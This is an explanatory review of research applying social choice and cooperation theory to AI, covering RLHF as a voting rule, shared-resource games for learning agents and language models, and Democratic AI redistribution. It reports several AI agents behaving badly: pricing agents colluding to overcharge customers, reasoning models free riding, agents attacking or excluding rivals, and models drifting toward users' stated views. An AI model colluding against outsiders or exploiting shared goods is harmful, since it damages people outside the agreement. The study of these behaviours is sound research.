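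Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states their theorem for voting rules that involve neither chance nor payments and that allow at least three options to win. If voting honestly is always best for every voter under such a rule, the rule must be a dictatorship.

There are exceptions when people have simpler preferences. Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators who rate a chatbot's answer at 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, and who each want the group's rating to be as close as possible to their own. If the group uses the average, which is 5, the first evaluator can pull it down to 4 by dishonestly giving a 0. If the group uses the median, or middle rating, the result stays at 6 even if the first evaluator does this.

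Payments are another way around the theorem, as in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest auctions and payments for AI assistants whose users want the same thing. If two assistants are trying to book the same hotel room, one could give it up in return for a payment, then spend the money on something that matters more to its user. The paper also cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, which could give people who can afford them an unfair advantage.

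### Human feedback as an election

Developers train language models on people's preferences, which can conflict as they do in elections. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. They then tune the language model to produce answers with high scores.

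A reward model gives each answer a single score, even when people disagree about what a good answer is. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers are therefore already combining people's preferences, but without deciding how. To apply social choice theory, they would have to ask whose feedback to collect, in what form, and which rule to use to combine it. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make the result fairer, reduce the risk of missing something important, and win more public support, but they offer no experiments to test these claims.

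They propose several changes to training. A jury, rather than one evaluator, could rank the answers to each prompt, and developers could combine the rankings with a chosen voting method before training the reward model. Alternatively, developers could train a program to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, simulate a representative population, and use a welfare function to combine the predicted ratings. They could also hold a simulated vote each time someone uses the chatbot. In constitutional AI, where developers train a model on written principles, they could treat each principle as a voter with its own ranking of the answers.

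### Why standard training resembles a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule standard training follows. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b depends on the difference between their scores, r:

P(a over b) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

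If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen over the other, and a lead of 1 point raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate against the others equals its actual average win rate. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the scores must rank the answers by how often they actually win, which is the Borda order. With the 23 ballots above, C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20, so the reward model would give C the highest score.

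A Borda count ignores how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not hear about a grant for low-income students. If the information makes each low-income student 10 points better off and each of the others 1 point worse off, it benefits users by 1.2 points on average. But 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the trained chatbot leaves it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

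The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. If disagreement affects all answers in the same random way, the Borda order usually matches the order of average benefit. Many developers collect several opinions on each pair but keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues show that training then ranks answers instead by how many others they beat head-to-head. They also trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players, so only its application to human feedback is new.

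Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when raters follow different instructions. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, versus 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness. They then trained a model that gave each answer a range of scores, and compared answers by the low end of their ranges. This cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

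### Paraphrases and unanimous preferences

Suppose three of five people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins when these are the only two answers. If we add a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B, the Borda count gives A 6 points and B 7, so B wins. This example shows two known flaws of the Borda count. Near-copies can change the winner, and, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, an option that beats every other head-to-head can still lose. Near-copies are a serious concern for chatbots, which often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide when two answers count as close.

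Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text instead of scoring each answer independently, so they can violate even the condition that the group must follow a unanimous preference. Luise Ge and colleagues proved this for linear models, which add up weighted features, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024).

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example of one person and three answers. The person values the first feature at 0.5 and the second at 1, and the answers have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The person likes the first answer best and the third slightly more than the second. The total size of the model's weights is limited, and the first answer differs from the other two far more than they differ from each other, almost entirely in the first feature. The best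 fit therefore puts almost all the weight on that feature and ranks the third answer last. With several people, disagreements can limit the weights similarly, and the model may then reverse a preference they all share.

More complex reward models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some simple neural networks. They also proved that linear models respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions equally and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. Real data rarely meet these conditions, but developers could choose comparisons that come closer. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead introduces a different learning algorithm, which violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard method on both real and artificial data.

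### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Even a perfect reward model would not measure how strongly people feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average benefit can be lost as a result. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves. It depends on β, a measure of how reliably people choose what is better for them. When β is 5, someone choosing between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0 picks the better one more than 99% of the time. Even so, if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about 2.5, however many people take part.

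Nash learning from human feedback comes closest to this limit. It is named after Nash's idea of equilibrium in games and is unrelated to the Nash welfare function. It looks for a mix of answers that does at least as well as any other mix when people compare them, instead of scoring each answer. With the 23 ballots above, it gives B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11, so the Borda winner is now the least likely answer. When β is large, the worst-case distortion of standard training is at least about twice that of Nash learning. It can be far higher if the tuned model has to stay close to the original one, as developers usually require. Gölz and colleagues do not show how often anything like these worst cases occurs in practice.

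Asking each person more questions would help. If half of all comparisons favour each of two answers, people may be indifferent or split into two camps with strong opposing views. A utilitarian may not mind the difference, but someone who wants to protect the worst-off would. According to Halpern and colleagues, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which kinds of people make up the population. Developers could then apply whichever welfare function they choose.

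Asking raters more questions does not guarantee honest answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one dishonest rater can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone. But a method that makes honesty every rater's best strategy can also perform badly. With 10 raters, it achieves at most a tenth of the possible welfare in the worst case. The paper proposes estimating each rater's preferences separately and using the median, as in the ratings example. Raters then gain almost nothing by lying, and the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but only under strong assumptions about the data and the range of behaviour the model can learn.

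### Doubts about the voting model

Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig doubt that voting is the right model for training, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Their objection is that an election has a short list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce a practically endless number of answers and changes as developers collect more feedback. The Borda result still holds for a fixed set of answers, but a voting rule's guarantees may not carry over to answers that nobody has compared.

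A group may not need a single decision. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up. Developers could similarly build different systems for groups with different values, though this could divide people unnecessarily and lead to conflict between the systems. It also wouldn't help people who share one fund, or a government that needs one policy for all its citizens.

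*Axiomatic Choice* (2025) raises the more basic objection that people care about how a decision is made as well as its outcome, and that a ranking of fixed options can hide why people ranked them that way. It proposes turning a wider range of people's views about good decisions into formal conditions, then using those conditions both to choose an outcome and to explain it. But if people express these views in their own words, developers have to decide whether a complaint should change a score or rule out a kind of behaviour.

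## Can AI agents be given human-like concern for others?

Unlike a planner, an AI agent in a social dilemma has its own payoff, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to increase that payoff regardless of the effect on others. Starting in 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind studied how groups of these agents use a shared resource, then gave them versions of the social preferences that economists and psychologists had found in people. In more recent experiments, researchers put language models in similar dilemmas and try to influence their behavior with written instructions.

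### Self-interested learners

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that collect apples in a simple video game. New apples grow faster where more apples remain nearby, and once agents pick an area bare, nothing grows there until the game restarts. Each agent learns only from its own score. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing the beam doesn't directly add or subtract points.

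An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably, but groups at first did not. For about 900 games the agents were clumsy pickers and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at picking that they stripped the map about halfway through each game, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, and it ended slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to shoot their rivals with a beam, which left fewer agents picking at any one time, but they had not learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the harvest was much less sustainable.

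In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, earning more than they did. Inequality was also higher on maps where agents could easily shut one another out. Self-interested agents can therefore preserve a resource, but in this game they did so by excluding other agents from the commons, which few groups of people would call fair.

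### Envy and guilt in the reward

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried to get cooperation by changing what the agents learn from. They used two games, each with five agents. Harvest is a common-pool game much like the one above. The chance that an apple grows in an empty spot is zero with no apples nearby, 0.5% with one, 2% with two and 5% with three or more. Cleanup is a public goods game. Apples grow in an orchard only if the water supply is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in the water. Some agent has to leave the orchard to clean it, and the others can eat the resulting apples. In both games an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

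The Fehr–Schmidt formula for inequity aversion compares what players have at the end of a single round. In a video game, rewards arrive at different moments, so an agent that picks an apple now would look richer than a neighbour that picked one a second earlier. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a smoothed reward, e, a running total in which older rewards fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

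Here rᵢ(t) is what agent i earns at step t. The discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, and a second number, λ, together determine how fast old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the agent picks it, 0.9 a step later and 0.81 the step after that. The agent then learns from an adjusted reward, u, rather than from its score:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − αᵢ × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − βᵢ × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

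As before, α is the envy weight, β is the guilt weight, and the sums run over the other agents. Suppose three agents in Cleanup each pick an apple at every step while two clean. With γλ at 0.9, each picker's smoothed reward settles at 10 and each cleaner's at 0. A picker with a guilt weight of 0.05 loses 0.05 × (10 + 10)/4, or 0.25 points, at every step, so an apple is worth only 0.75 points to it. A cleaner with an envy weight of 5 loses 5 × 30/4, or 37.5 points. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with these weights. The weights are hard to compare with estimates for people because smoothing enlarges the gaps between agents' rewards.

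Guilt led agents to cooperate in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group's total return was high. Cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to shrink its lead, because it grows apples for the others. Envy didn't help in this game. It can lead an agent to fine those who stay in the orchard, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest the results were reversed. Guilt brought only a small improvement, because an agent's lead there depends on where the apples are and is a poor sign of overharvesting. Envy worked well even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others just as they were taking too much, and they learned to hold back. But the fines destroyed a large part of what the group had gained, as punishment often does in experiments with people.

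Hughes and colleagues argue that the crude numerical equivalents of both feelings act as an early warning. The damage from overharvesting comes long after the apples have been eaten, so it is hard for a learning program to connect the two. An immediate penalty is much easier to learn from. The benefit disappeared when they delayed the penalty, which supports this explanation.

Hughes and colleagues raise two objections to the simpler idea of giving every agent the group's total reward. Agents would earn rewards for what others did, so some might learn to do nothing useful, and privacy might prevent a designer from knowing everyone's rewards. The second objection also applies to their own method, in which every agent sees the smoothed rewards of all the others.

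Envy can also lead agents to harm others. In a small side experiment, an agent with half as many apples as its neighbour could press a button that destroyed the neighbour's apples, though it gained nothing by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button, while selfish ones did not.

### Aiming for a ratio

In social psychology, a person's social value orientation is how they prefer to divide resources between themselves and others. An individualist cares only about their own share. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) explains that a prosocial person wants the largest combined total for everyone, an altruist wants the most for others, and a competitive person wants the largest lead over others.

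McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an angle:

θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

An agent that gets all the reward has an angle θ of 0°, one that gets the same as the others has 45°, and one that gets nothing while the others earn something has 90°. If an agent earns 3 points and the others average 1, the angle is about 18°. The designer gives each agent a target angle, and the agent learns from its own reward minus w × |target − θ|, where w sets the size of the penalty for missing the target. The penalty depends only on the ratio of rewards, so 1 point each fits a 45° target as well as 10 points each, but the agent's own reward still favors 10.

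McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, in random groups of five, on Cleanup and a version of Harvest. All agents had the same target in some populations, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the total return and an equality score, which runs from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

| Population | Harvest: return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
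|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (prosocial) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists were productive but very unequal. Someone still had to collect the apples, so a few agents specialized in that while most worked for the group. The mixed populations avoided this, and their median return was higher, at 27.8 in Harvest and 14.4 in Cleanup, compared with 15.8 and 4.2 in the uniform populations.

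McKee and colleagues credit the variety of targets, but their design doesn't quite establish that variety was the cause. They didn't train a uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed group may instead have succeeded because its members were slightly less than fully altruistic. At 45°, the only average they tested in both uniform and mixed populations, variety made little difference. The evidence that the targets changed behaviour is stronger. In the mixed populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher angles more often spared the last apple in a patch, kept further from one another, and left to clean while there were still apples to pick.

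These two designs are now mostly of historical interest. They show that a formula fitted to human choices can change what a learning agent does, but each agent was a small network trained from scratch on one game, and the designer had to find the formula's weights by trial and error. An agent built on a language model is already trained on human writing, and most experimenters influence it through the instructions they give it.

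### Language models sharing a fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month. If they catch more, the stock shrinks. The fishery collapses when fewer than 5 tons are left. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river, use the same arithmetic. The researchers worded the instructions to explain the rules without nudging the agents towards greed or cooperation.

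Most of the 15 models never kept a resource going for the full 12 months, and several emptied it in the first month. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. The four most successful models overused the resource 22% more when they could not talk to each other. This fits the experiments in which people cooperated more after making promises they could not enforce.

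The models may have failed because they were greedy or because they could not foresee the result. Piatti and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they asked models to choose a catch without a group, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the fishery going longer. This is some evidence for their explanation, but more capable models tend to do better at everything, so the correlation cannot show which skill mattered.

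To make the consequences easier to see, Piatti and colleagues borrowed a question from everyday morality: "What if everybody did that?" Philosophers and psychologists call this universalization. Taking one extra fish does no harm, but if everyone did it, there would soon be no fish left. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine and colleagues found that adults and children may judge a harmless act wrong if it would cause harm when everyone who wanted to do it did. They may judge the same act acceptable when hardly anyone else wants to do it.

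When a sentence was added to each agent's memory in GovSim, warning that if everyone took more than a certain amount there would be less next month, the models sustained the resource for four months longer on average. But the sentence included the sustainable limit, so the agents no longer had to calculate it, whereas people in Levine's experiments had to work out the consequences for themselves. The improvement could come from the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same, from the number, or from both. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) used the same wording, so it could not separate them either. A better test would give some agents only the number and others only the question.

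*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) built on GovSim to study agents that govern themselves. But the survival rates above are for models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models may do much better at the arithmetic.

### Reasoning models that free ride

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that some models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated much less than models without that training, which suggests that poor foresight is not the only obstacle to cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with instructions that set no goal. Each received 20 tokens per round, and the common fund grew by 60% before the group split it equally. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not.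 A reward cost the sender 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost the sender 1 and took 3 from the recipient.

The table shows selected results. A free rider here is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer, and a high contributor is one that contributed at least 15.

| Model | Average contribution | High contributors | Free riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% | 46.8 |
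| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |

None of the four conventional models free rode, while o1-mini did so more than two-thirds of the time. This doesn't prove that reasoning causes free riding, since the models also differ in their training. Comparing o3-mini at its three reasoning settings is fairer. More reasoning raised the average contribution and produced many more generous agents, but the highest setting also produced many free riders. Groups at that setting earned the least of all, less than the 40 tokens each agent would have had if nobody had contributed. Their contributions alone would have left each agent with about 47 tokens, so punishments must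 have destroyed the rest.

The cooperative models did not behave quite like people either. In the human experiment on which the game is based, participants contributed about 18 tokens and punished more often than they rewarded. The conventional models relied almost entirely on rewards, except for GPT-4o mini, which still rewarded twice as often as it punished. These models might therefore struggle against a determined free rider, but the study didn't test this because each group consisted of identical models.

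### Can others exploit a generous agent?

A system that always cooperates encourages others to exploit it. Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", because guilt sustained cooperation in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma that García and Traulsen analyse shows why. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns nothing. After each round there is a 90% chance of another, so a game lasts 10 rounds on average. Two unconditional cooperators can expect 30 points each, but a defector who meets one of them can expect 40. If the other player instead uses tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move, the defector gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. That gives an expected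 total of 13, compared with 30 for cooperating.

Designers could therefore make an agent's concern for others conditional, like that of most of the students in Zurich. But this doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a group in which everyone defects is also stable. And in a population where everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators do just as well as those who use tit for tat, so the unconditional cooperators can increase by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. Conditional cooperation also requires agents to recognize one another. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, names changed every round, so no agent could repay another individually.

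Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had already fished together for three months. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. But the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and catches became much less equal. Besides talking, these groups needed a way to stop a newcomer they could not persuade.

### Does prompted concern last?

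An instruction that makes a model cooperative may have less effect after a longer conversation, or when someone words the situation differently. The best recent evidence comes from a study of moral advice, *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The conversations used 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against. Half came from everyday life, and half were dilemmas an AI agent might face. The study tested only whether the advice stayed the same when nothing relevant had changed, not whether it was right.

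Depending on the model, swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the advice in 13 to 22% of cases. The models tended to favour the later reason, but mainly when the reasons came in separate messages. Giving the reasons in one message rather than two reversed the advice in 10 to 24% of cases. When users said what they thought they should do, GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models moved slightly towards that view, by up to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 did not change significantly. All four models ignored irrelevant remarks about the weather and responded to relevant new facts, though Claude's advice barely changed when those facts favoured acting in the AI-agent dilemmas.

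More reasoning does not seem to fix this. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on 1,200 cases and found that their verdicts still depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. Training for consistency may not be enough either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), models trained on their own moral arguments became more decisive but remained easy to sway.

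These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, some of the instability may have little to do with morality. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that one well-known bias comes from how the answers are presented rather than from a change in moral judgement. That is reassuring about what the model has learned, but less so for anyone affected by an agent that acts on the answer. Second, Tennant and colleagues studied advice, so their results don't show how often an agent would overfish because it heard the argument for restraint first.

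A developer can reduce the risk without waiting for a more stable model. The agent could consider each decision several times, with the arguments in a different order each time, and ask a person when the answers differ. For a shared resource, the software could also cap each agent's catch so that the survival of the fish doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt.

### Cooperation against outsiders

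Agents that overcome a social dilemma among themselves can make everyone else worse off. Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them 5 coins per unit. Customers will buy 10 units in total at a price of 8, or 8 units at a price of 10, and they always go to the cheaper shop. If both shops charge 8, each earns 15 coins. If both charge 10, each earns 20. But a shop that charges 8 while its rival charges 10 earns 30 and leaves the rival with nothing. The shops are in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means keeping the price at 10. If both cooperate, they earn 10 coins more in total than if both charged 8, but their customers pay 16 coins more for the 8 units they still buy and go without two others.

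Experiments suggest that software can learn to collude on prices without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple reinforcement learners compete on price in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. This is the same kind of conditional cooperation that protects an agent from exploitation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-4 also set high prices, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high. Both studies used simulations, so they do not show how often real sellers' software colludes.

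Giving the agents more concern for others would not help if "others" means only the other agents. The formulas of Hughes and McKee average only over the players in the game, so two pricing agents with a strong dislike of inequality could share their excess profits equally and incur no penalty. Designers would have to add the customers to the formula, which means estimating how each price affects people whose rewards the agents never see. Asking "What if everybody did that?" has the same weakness, because the shops would all benefit if every shop charged 10.

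*Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), from the think tank Centre for Human Progress, describes a project by Levine and the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna, who see collusion as one of the main risks of agents that bargain with one another. They plan to judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness, because a lasting norm can still be a bad one. One standard, drawn from contractualism, is whether the people affected by an agreement could accept it, which the shops' customers presumably could not.

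## Can an AI learn a way of sharing money that people will vote for?

Hughes, McKee and their colleagues decided in advance what kind of concern their agents should have. Anyone who builds a planner for Ana's game must make a similar decision, because they have to choose a training goal, and that goal determines much of what will count as fair. Koster and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, let the players make part of that decision. They trained a planner to win the votes of the people whose money it divides, a method they called Democratic AI.

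The game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group. Contributions grow by a factor of 1.6, and a redistribution rule then divides the whole fund.

### One round under three rules

Koster and colleagues first measured how people behave under the three hand-made rules from Ana's game: equal sharing (strict egalitarian), payment by contribution (libertarian), and payment by the share of their endowment that players contribute (liberal egalitarian). Suppose Ana again has 10 coins and gives 5, while Ben, Chloe and Dan each have 4 and give all of them. The 17 coins become 27.2.

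| Rule | Paid to Ana | Paid to each of the others | Ana takes home | Ana takes home if she gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| Payment by contribution | 8 | 6.4 | 13 | 10 |
| Payment by share of endowment | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10 |

Under equal sharing, every player, including Ana, does best by giving nothing. When 756 people played the game, contributions under this rule fell over the ten rounds, as in most public goods experiments. Under payment by contribution, they rose because players got back 1.6 coins for each coin they gave. But this rule also preserves Ana's advantage.

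Payment by share of endowment narrows the gap but leaves Ana with 8.9 coins, less than the 10 she would have had by giving nothing. If she gave everything, she would receive a quarter of 35.2 coins, or 8.8. In the experiment, the poorer players quickly learned to give more under this rule, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat. The rich player also gave less in groups where the others were poorer. If Ana stops giving, the others receive 6.4 coins each instead of 7.8, no more than they would get under payment by contribution.

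Tacchetti and colleagues describe a dilemma for a planner that needs votes. The poorer majority dislikes a rule that lets the rich player's lead grow, but if a rule passes too much of the rich player's money to the others, that player has no reason to contribute it.

### From recorded play to a trained rule

Koster and colleagues repeated a four-step method several times. They began by collecting about 4,000 records of people playing pilot versions of the game under various rules and endowments.

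They then used the records to train virtual players, each a small neural network with some memory of earlier rounds. The network takes in what all four players held, gave and got back in the last round, and outputs a probability for each possible contribution from 0 to 10 coins. Training raises the probability of the contributions that the real players made next.

The virtual players also vote, using a simple formula. The probability that a player prefers rule A to rule B is

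P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

Here R is the total that the player receives from the fund over ten rounds, divided by the player's endowment. If Ben, whose endowment is 4, receives 4 more coins under A than under B, he votes for A with a probability of about 80%. Ana would need 10 more coins for the same probability. Koster and colleagues chose this measure because it had best predicted real votes in the pilots. The formula leaves out the coins that players keep and what anyone else receives.

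The third step was to train the rule, which required an opposing rule. Koster and colleagues built a family of hand-made rules with two adjustable settings. One setting, v, mixes payment by contribution (v = 0) with payment by the share of endowment contributed (v = 1). At v = 0.5, Ana would receive 5.9 coins in the round above and the others 7.1 each. The other setting, w, determines how far a player's payout depends on their own giving rather than on everyone else's. At w = 1 only their own giving counts, and at w = ¼ everyone receives the same.

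The virtual players then voted between pairs of these rules. The majorities did not form a cycle. Payment by share of endowment became the opponent because it beat every other rule, though it won only about 53% of the votes against payment by contribution.

At each of 10,000 training steps, the program simulated 512 games under the current version of the new rule and 512 under the opposing rule, counted the 2,048 votes, and adjusted the new rule to win more of them. The rule is also a neural network. It takes in each player's endowment, contribution and share of endowment given in the current round, and outputs four shares that add up to 1. It has no memory, so it cannot punish players for what they did in earlier rounds, and a player's seat does not affect their share.

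Finally, Koster and colleagues tested the rule on new people and used the records to improve the virtual players. They called the final version the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, referred to here as "the learned rule".

### How people voted

In the main test, each group played ten practice rounds with equal sharing, then ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in an order that varied between groups. Players then voted for which of these two rules they wanted to play under again for money. A rule's chance of being used in the last four rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly. The screen called the rules only "referee A" and "referee B", so players had to work out from their payouts what each one rewarded.

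The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal sharing, 60.8% against payment by contribution and 54.5% against payment by share of endowment. It led equal sharing and payment by contribution at every level of inequality. But it had no reliable lead over payment by share of endowment in the two most unequal settings, where the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins and its vote share was 47.4%.

Some totals in Koster and colleagues' article are inconsistent. The vote counts in the chart give 48.8% rather than 47.4%, and 62.8% rather than 60.8% against payment by contribution. The three contests also add up to 3,260 votes, although the stated number of participants is 2,508. None of these differences changes the winner of a contest.

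More importantly, the 54.5% was raised by the two contests in which all four players started with 10 coins. Payment by contribution and payment by share of endowment are the same rule in that setting, and the learned rule won 64.5% of the votes against it in the larger contest. In the four unequal settings together, the learned rule won 711 of 1,372 votes against payment by share of endowment, or 51.8%. So when players started with different amounts, a rule that philosophers had already described was almost as popular as the one the AI found.

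The virtual players' votes only roughly predicted those of real people. According to the preprint of Koster, Balaguer and colleagues' *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), virtual players gave the learned rule 51 to 52% of their votes against payment by share of endowment in all five settings. Among real people, the figure ranged from 46.0 to 64.5%.

### Why small contributions earn almost nothing

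The learned rule broadly pays players according to the share of their endowment they give. The main exception is that players who give less than about half receive almost nothing.

The rule always pays out the whole fund, so any money a low contributor doesn't earn goes to the others. This both punishes holding back and rewards generosity. Unlike the punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiments, it destroys no money.

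The learned rule has no simple formula, but an invented rule with a similar effect shows how it can discourage small contributions and encourage large ones. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, three of them give 5, and the rule divides the fund in proportion to the square of each contribution. If the fourth player, Dan, gives 2 coins, he gets back only 1.4, whereas dividing the fund in proportion to the contributions themselves would return 3.2. If he gives 5, both rules return 8. If he gives all 10, he gets 22.9 instead of 16.

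A rule that rewards contributions more strongly than payment by contribution wins more votes, even though payment by contribution already makes giving everything the best choice when endowments are equal. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that the extra reward helped people who did not know the rule discover faster that giving earns them more. The fund then grows sooner, which gives everyone more reason to vote for the rule.

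Koster and colleagues conclude instead that people in social dilemmas prefer rules that can sanction free riders. Many people probably do, judging by how much the students in Zurich paid to punish free riders. But the training cannot establish this, because the virtual players voted only according to their own payouts. They got no satisfaction from seeing a free rider lose, so the sanction must have won their votes by raising those payouts.

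The rule doesn't use information from earlier rounds, so Koster and colleagues could draw it as a map showing the rich player's share of the fund for every combination of contributions by the rich player and the others. Players rated the rule more transparent and predictable than equal sharing. This is surprising, since equal sharing is about as predictable as a rule can be, and players may have been rating how much they liked the rule.

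### Rational players and human referees

If people learn to earn as much as they can, a designer could train the rule on simulated selfish players, without the recordings. Koster and colleagues tried this with "rational" players. After each round, these players changed their contributions in the direction that would raise their own immediate earnings, assuming that nobody else changed. They voted by the same formula as the virtual players, so the two groups differed only in how they played.

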